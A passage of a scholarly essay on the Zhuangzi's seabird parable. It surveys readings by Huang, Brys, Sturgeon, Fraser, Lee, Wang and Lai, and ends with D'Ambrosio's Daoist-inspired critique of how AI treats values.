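Brys treats Hundun's death similarly. Huang can find a moral in it if using the mind like a mirror, which the preceding lines praise, means responding to others according to their natures. He supports that interpretation with his reading of the "fixed mind" in chapter 2. Brys says only that the story cannot establish this reading, not that it is wrong.

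Bo Le is a more difficult case for Brys, because chapter 9 explicitly accuses him of a crime (*zui*), which is that the horses learned to cheat and steal. Brys argues that even if this also went against their nature, that need not be what made it a crime. He gives the example of a country where flag-burning is legal but destroying government property is not. Someone who burns a ministry's flag there commits a crime because the flag is government property, not because burning flags is illegal. He adds that a person could rationally want to become a robber, so teaching someone to rob need not go against that person's rational desires.

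This argument is weaker than the rest, because the same chapter also says that the artisan's crime is to mutilate raw material to make vessels, which sounds very much like a complaint about violating a thing's nature. The passage gives Huang little help with desires, though. The writer does ask whether clay wishes to fit the compass, but clay is even less likely than a seabird to have rational desires.

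The comparison with Lady Li is also loose. She probably doesn't come to harm in the relevant sense, since the point of her story is that she was wrong to think she had. Nobody in her story considers how best to treat her, whereas Confucius compares two ways of treating a bird and plainly prefers one. The closing remark about what is right (*yi*) counts against Brys too. A storyteller can criticise a character without saying so outright, and few readers finish the parable thinking that the marquis merely chose an inefficient method.

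Even so, Brys's main conclusion holds. A reader who finds a moral in the seabird story still has to choose among several. The marquis may have gone wrong by ignoring the bird's wishes, its nature or its welfare, or by failing to find out what it was. Patient moral relativism fits the story, but so do other theories, and the story gives no reason to prefer it. The story does support a method of deciding how to treat others, which is to consider the recipient before choosing what to give.

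### Abhorrent standards

Relativist readings of the *Zhuangzi* face a further problem, which Sturgeon illustrates with an extreme case in *The Daoist Nazi Problem*. He imagines people who follow a "Nazi Dao", a way of life that includes killing innocent babies for fun and that they can justify to their own satisfaction. The problem is whether a follower of the *Zhuangzi* can condemn them. According to *To Argue as Zhuangzi Argues* (2024), the sinologist Chad Hansen held that all we can learn from the *Zhuangzi* about the similar "Hitler problem" is that "Hitler happened".

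Patient moral relativism does better here because it applies the victims' standard, not the killers'. But babies, like seabirds, have no rational desires, so Huang would have to appeal to the parents or to the babies' nature. Sturgeon's own solution is to prefer commitments that hold up from a wider range of perspectives. The Nazi's commitments fail from the standpoint of the babies, their parents and nearly everyone else, so he is more stupid than wrong. Sturgeon would also ask him whether he would accept the practice for his own babies, or for himself as an infant, a question very close to the Golden Rule.

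A reader named Bill objected that everything then depends on how one counts perspectives, since there may be more ways of being destructive than constructive. Sturgeon replied that the aim is to find conduct acceptable to both sides, not to choose between them. He cited a monkey keeper in the *Zhuangzi* whose monkeys are furious at getting three nuts in the morning and four in the evening, but happy with four and then three. This works because the total stays the same and the keeper gives up nothing, but it is hard to imagine a similar arrangement between a murderer and a baby.

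Huang's view has more trouble when the abhorrent standard belongs to the recipient. Suppose a customer believes that his race is superior and wants the shopkeeper to bow to him. He has considered the alternatives and reasoned about them, however badly, so his desire may well count as rational. By his standard, a shopkeeper who refuses to bow treats him wrongly. Huang could reply that demanding the bow is also a way of treating the shopkeeper, who does not wish it. But that shows only that the demand is wrong, and the refusal still goes against the customer's standard.

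Huang's work on toleration suggests a solution, because he asks people to respect only differences to which nobody could reasonably object. Racism is not one of them, so the shopkeeper could refuse. But someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and they cannot do so by the customer's own standard.

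## Rules, empathy and later uses of the story

The seabird died because the marquis treated it according to his protocol for honoured guests. He may have needed a better rule, such as Huang's Copper Rule, or perhaps nobody should decide how to treat others by applying rules. Jung Lee read Daoist ethics in the second way in *The Ethical Foundations of Early Daoism* (2014), calling it "a form of moral particularism". Chris Fraser uses the seabird story to argue against Lee's reading in *Zhuangzi and Particularism* (2022).

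### Reasons without principles

Particularists believe that general rules play no basic part in moral judgement. Lee takes his version from the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who starts from the fact that the same feature can count against one act and in favour of another. Fraser gives the example of lying, which is wrong when done to cheat elderly investors but may be right when done to hide peaceful protesters from a fascist police force. Dancy concludes that reasons belong to particular situations, and that a perceptive person could judge well without any principles. He does not object to rules of thumb, but he thinks an expert could drop them.

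On Lee's reading, Daoists attune themselves to the dao case by case and give rules no authority, even provisionally. He thinks rules also do harm by limiting what a person can imagine doing. The marquis would be a good example, since a banquet was the only way he could think of to treat the seabird as a guest.

Fraser accepts much of this as a description of the *Zhuangzi* but denies that it amounts to particularism. Part of his case is a general argument against Dancy. A general principle can let circumstances change whether something counts in favour of an act. A utilitarian, for example, can say that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is sadistic. Fraser also doubts that a reason can apply to only one case. Anyone who calls a killing wrong because the victim was blameless and unwilling implies that the same fact would count against other killings.

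Dancy seems to expect principles to create reasons, much as the rules of chess make it illegal to move a pawn four squares. Fraser thinks principles only need to describe what sorts of things are reasons, and that they can have exceptions. He calls such principles "defeasible", meaning they hold unless something in the situation defeats them. Similarly, a match lights when struck unless it is wet or there is too little oxygen. Parents who tell a child not to shove a playmate and grab her toy are teaching a general rule of this kind.

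### The protocol for an honoured guest

In Fraser's reading of the parable, the marquis's banquet was the proper way to receive a visiting dignitary. He gave the bird the title of honoured guest and treated it accordingly, without considering that crowds and music would probably frighten it.

The closing remark is that names stop at the facts. For early Chinese thinkers, a name indicated how to treat a thing as well as what it was. Calling an animal an ox meant using it for ploughing, while a horse was for transport. Fraser therefore takes "names" to include the fixed rules that come with them. When the rules for guests do not suit a particular guest, the host should go by the facts about that guest.

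Lee could agree with all of this. But Confucius then explains in general terms what the marquis should have done. Birds need forests, water and small fish. Confucius has never met this bird and does not need to, because he knows what birds are like. Fraser concludes that Confucius is criticizing the rigid use of a rule, not rules as such. What is right depends on the situation, which is contextualism, but a person can work it out by drawing on many defeasible norms.

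A particularist can reply that seabirds doing well on water is a fact of natural history. Dancy never denied that there are general facts about birds, only that moral judgement depends on general principles about what people should do. To answer him, Fraser needs to find a general norm in the story as well as general facts. The best candidate is the advice to nourish a bird with a bird's nourishment, which is about birds in general. Dancy could still call it a rule of thumb. The parable therefore does not refute particularism, but it gives no support to Lee's stronger claim that rules lack even provisional authority.

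It is also uncertain whether the story recommends many norms or a single broad one. Fraser admits that readers could take it to recommend one flexibly applied norm, such as "nurture yourself and others". But he thinks it more likely recommends several, because of the later lines about fish and people and about the ancient sages.

The older tale in the *Discourses* illustrates why a rule about seabirds has to allow exceptions. The Yuanju was apparently sheltering from a storm, so a host who promptly sent it back to sea because seabirds belong there would have put it in danger.

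### The tree, the goose and the drowning woman

Other chapters support Fraser's argument more than the seabird story does. In chapter 20, Zhuang Zhou and his students see a huge tree that woodcutters have left alone because its timber is useless. Later they visit a friend, who tells a servant to kill a goose for dinner and to choose the one that cannot honk. The next day the students point out that being useless saved the tree but killed the goose, and they ask which policy their teacher would adopt.

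Zhuang Zhou replies that no fixed policy will keep a person out of trouble, not even a compromise between being useful and being useless. He says one should rise or sink as the occasion requires, "taking harmonizing as a measure". Lee can cite the rejection of fixed policies in his support, but the appeal to harmony is awkward for him because harmony is a general standard, though a vague one.

The speaker in Chapter 17 gives a more detailed account, saying that people who know the dao are adept in the "patterns" (*li*) of things and that they learn from this to "weigh" (*quan*). Fraser explains weighing with two cases from other early texts. The Mohists, a rival school, held that cutting off a finger is normally a harm but is right if it is the only way to save the hand. Mencius held that a man should grab hold of a drowning woman even though propriety forbids him to touch her. In both cases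 something more important outweighs the rule, which still applies on ordinary occasions.

Fraser finds the same idea at the end of the seabird speech, in the phrase *tiao da er fu chi*. He takes *tiao* to be another word for patterns and translates the phrase as "adeptly attaining the patterns and preserving welfare". This would make knowledge of general patterns part of the story's conclusion. The link is plausible, since both passages use the verb *da* for mastering the patterns, but the phrase is too obscure to be strong evidence, and different writers may have composed the two chapters.

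He uses the butcher Pao Ding in chapter 3 to show how general and particular knowledge work together. All cattle have joints and seams in roughly the same places, so what the butcher learned from earlier carcasses helps him with the next. But each carcass differs a little, and when he reaches a knotty part he has to slow down and look. The marquis had learned how to receive guests, but he did not slow down to consider how the seabird differed from his other guests.

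### The monkey-keeper's second offer

The monkey-keeper in chapter 2 succeeds where the marquis failed, though only at his second attempt. His monkeys were angry when he offered them three nuts and then four, so he won them over by offering four and then three. Fraser (2021), in *Finding a Way Together*, compares the monkeys' anger with the seabird's three-day refusal to eat. Both are signs that the treatment does not suit the recipient and that the person in charge should try something else.

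Chapter 2 distinguishes between imposing a judgement whatever the circumstances (*wei shi*) and adapting it to them (*yin shi*), and gives the keeper as an example of adapting. It also calls his approach "walking two ways" (*liang xing*), which Fraser explains as finding a course that both sides can accept, even if they disagree about which course is best. The keeper cares about the daily total of seven and can be flexible about breakfast.

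The marquis could have reasoned in the same way. If he wanted to honour the bird, he could have done so without the banquet. Fraser suggests putting the bird in a sanctuary, or letting it fly off and marking its visit with a commemorative plaque. Neither is the single correct answer, and he thinks many conflicts don't have one. The keeper, for example, could also have offered four nuts at both meals.

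The keeper is a limited model of how to treat others, though. The *Liezi*, another Daoist book, tells the same story as an example of how sages use cleverness to manage the foolish. The monkeys also remain in captivity. Fraser mentions that perhaps they should eventually go free and find their own nuts, which is close to what Confucius recommends for the seabird. The keeper notices reactions better than the marquis does, but it is less clear that he cares about the monkeys' good.

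### Compassion or ceremony

Whether the marquis wanted what was good for the bird is also open to dispute. Youru Wang (2024), in *Empathy in the Zhuangzi*, thinks he did but lacked empathy. Wang distinguishes affective empathy, sharing someone's feelings, from cognitive empathy, which includes taking their perspective. Wang's example of affective empathy is Mengsun Cai in chapter 6, who weeps when other people weep. This is an odd choice, because in the same passage he sheds no tears and feels no distress when his own mother dies.

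The seabird is a better example of what Wang has in mind. The marquis shows "blind compassion" because he means well by the bird but does not understand it. Wang groups the story with that of Hundun and takes both as advice to see things from the recipient's side. Wang says to consider the recipient's desire, need, purpose and living condition, but does not choose among them. Huang's critics would ask which of these takes priority when they conflict. They do not conflict for the seabird, because returning it to the water would suit all four.

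Fraser suggests a different motive, that the marquis took the bird for an auspicious omen, in effect an emissary from the spirits, and wanted to honour it. On this account he failed twice, harming the bird and spoiling his own celebration. Fraser uses this to argue against patient moral relativism. If the marquis's own purpose also matters, the bird's standard cannot be the only measure of what he did.

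Neither motive is in the text, since chapter 18 gives none and the writer of chapter 19 says only that the bird pleased the ruler. Compassion is usually a response to suffering, and in both versions the bird seems well until the ruler starts looking after it. There is more evidence for the omen, because the banquet keeps traces of a sacrifice and early commentators thought that Zang Wenzhong had taken the bird for a spirit. But Confucius describes the marquis as nourishing the bird, which sounds more like looking after a parent or an animal than receiving a sign from the spirits. It is somewhat more likely that the omen explains why the marquis acted, but the diagnosis does not depend on it.

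The two diagnoses call for different corrections. If the marquis lacked empathy, he should have seen that the bird was frightened, stopped the music and sent the crowd away. If he misjudged how to honour an omen, he should have asked what the ceremony was for and whether terrifying the bird served that purpose. The plaque makes sense only if he was honouring an omen, since it does nothing for the bird.

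Both corrections would save the bird in this case, but they could lead to different actions in another. Suppose the marquis's diviners had told him that the honour required keeping the bird in the temple, and that its death there would be lucky. Empathy would give him a reason to refuse that a wish to honour the omen would not.

Fraser faces a version of this problem, because he says that good conduct in the *Zhuangzi* comes from responding skilfully to a situation that includes others, not from care or concern for them. On this view, mistreating someone is a kind of clumsiness, like forcing a way through a crowd instead of joining the people already moving in the right direction. He concedes that this gives only a weak reason to treat others well. It gives even less protection to those who cannot obstruct anybody, since the angry monkeys can go on protesting but the seabird causes no further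 trouble once it is dead.

He can point to a line in chapter 22 about the sage dealing with things without injuring them, and to his own translation of the seabird speech, which ends with preserving welfare. Both sound like concern for the recipient, so his account probably needs to give such concern a slightly larger role than he allows.

Empathy can also fail, because a person can imagine another's position and still get it wrong. The marquis may have pictured himself as a stranger newly arrived in a foreign capital, who might well want a good dinner and some music. To do better, he needed to know something about birds. He could have seen that this one was frightened, but he could not have learned what it ate by looking at it. Zhan Qin similarly complained that Zang did not know what the bird was and was not able to ask.

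### How much a host can know

Chapter 17 of the *Zhuangzi* ends with a famous argument about whether a person can know how another creature feels. Zhuang Zhou watches minnows from a bridge over the Hao River and remarks that they are happy. His friend Huizi, a logician, objects that Zhuang Zhou is not a fish and cannot know. Zhuang Zhou eventually answers that he knew it from where he stood above the river. He claims more than a strict reading of the book's sceptical passages would allow.

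Karyn Lai, in *Environmental concern*, emphasises that everyone's perspective is limited. Her subject is anthropocentrism, the habit of judging the natural world by human interests. She mentions the marquis in only one sentence, with a note quoting the story, and takes her main examples from elsewhere in the *Zhuangzi*. In chapter 1, a cicada and a dove laugh at a giant bird called Peng because they cannot imagine flying so far. Peng's view is limited too, since from its height everything below looks blue. In chapter 2, the speaker asks who could settle an argument impartially, and finds that any judge must already agree or disagree with the parties.

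Lai concludes that people cannot help seeing the world from a human perspective, but that they are mistaken to assume no other perspective counts. She distinguishes this view from the claim that many sets of values are equally valid, which she does not find in the *Zhuangzi*. People in an environmental dispute can accept that others have legitimate concerns without first agreeing on a theory of value.

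The marquis fits this diagnosis well, because it never occurs to him that a banquet could look different to a bird. But unlike the cicada, which is physically unable to follow Peng, he could have learned what seabirds eat. Lai's note omits the lines about the forest, the rivers and the small fish. Those lines describe how to care for the bird, which takes more than recognizing that other perspectives exist. If the marquis had learned only to doubt his own perspective, he would have cancelled the banquet but still not known where to take the bird.

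Paul D'Ambrosio (2025), in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, published in the journal *Religions*, emphasizes even more strongly what people cannot know. His examples include Peng and a gardener who carries water to his plants by hand, but not the seabird story. Zigong, the disciple who hears about the seabird in chapter 18, recommends a simple lever for raising water, and the gardener refuses because using machines would make his heart mechanical.

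D'Ambrosio argues that values are largely unknowable and unpredictable, and that AI developers wrongly treat them as something to express mathematically. An ethical theory determines what matters before anyone applies it to a case. A consequentialist, for example, looks for results, and a care ethicist looks for relationships. He thinks an AI system does the same by treating every question as a calculation, and so "AI itself is an ethic". He illustrates mechanical thinking with the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a sweet whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she made him drink more water.

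D'Ambrosio is more sympathetic to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes machines that begin uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from people's behaviour. D'Ambrosio would have the machine remain uncertain and enhance people's preferences rather than try to maximise their fulfilment. He also notes that preferences can conflict or be harmful.

He concludes too quickly that no machine can learn values that nobody can define. He himself explains that programs learned to recognise cats and dogs once programmers stopped trying to define them and supplied labelled pictures instead. He is more convincing on the danger of learning from past behaviour, which includes past prejudice. He cites Sarah Brayne's work on predictive policing, in which the police go where a program sends them and find crime there because that is where they look.

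D'Ambrosio presents all this as reflection inspired by Daoism, not as the one correct reading of it, and he draws more on the *Laozi* than on the *Zhuangzi*. The seabird story would not have helped his case for unknowability, because in it Confucius knows what is good for the bird, including what it should eat.
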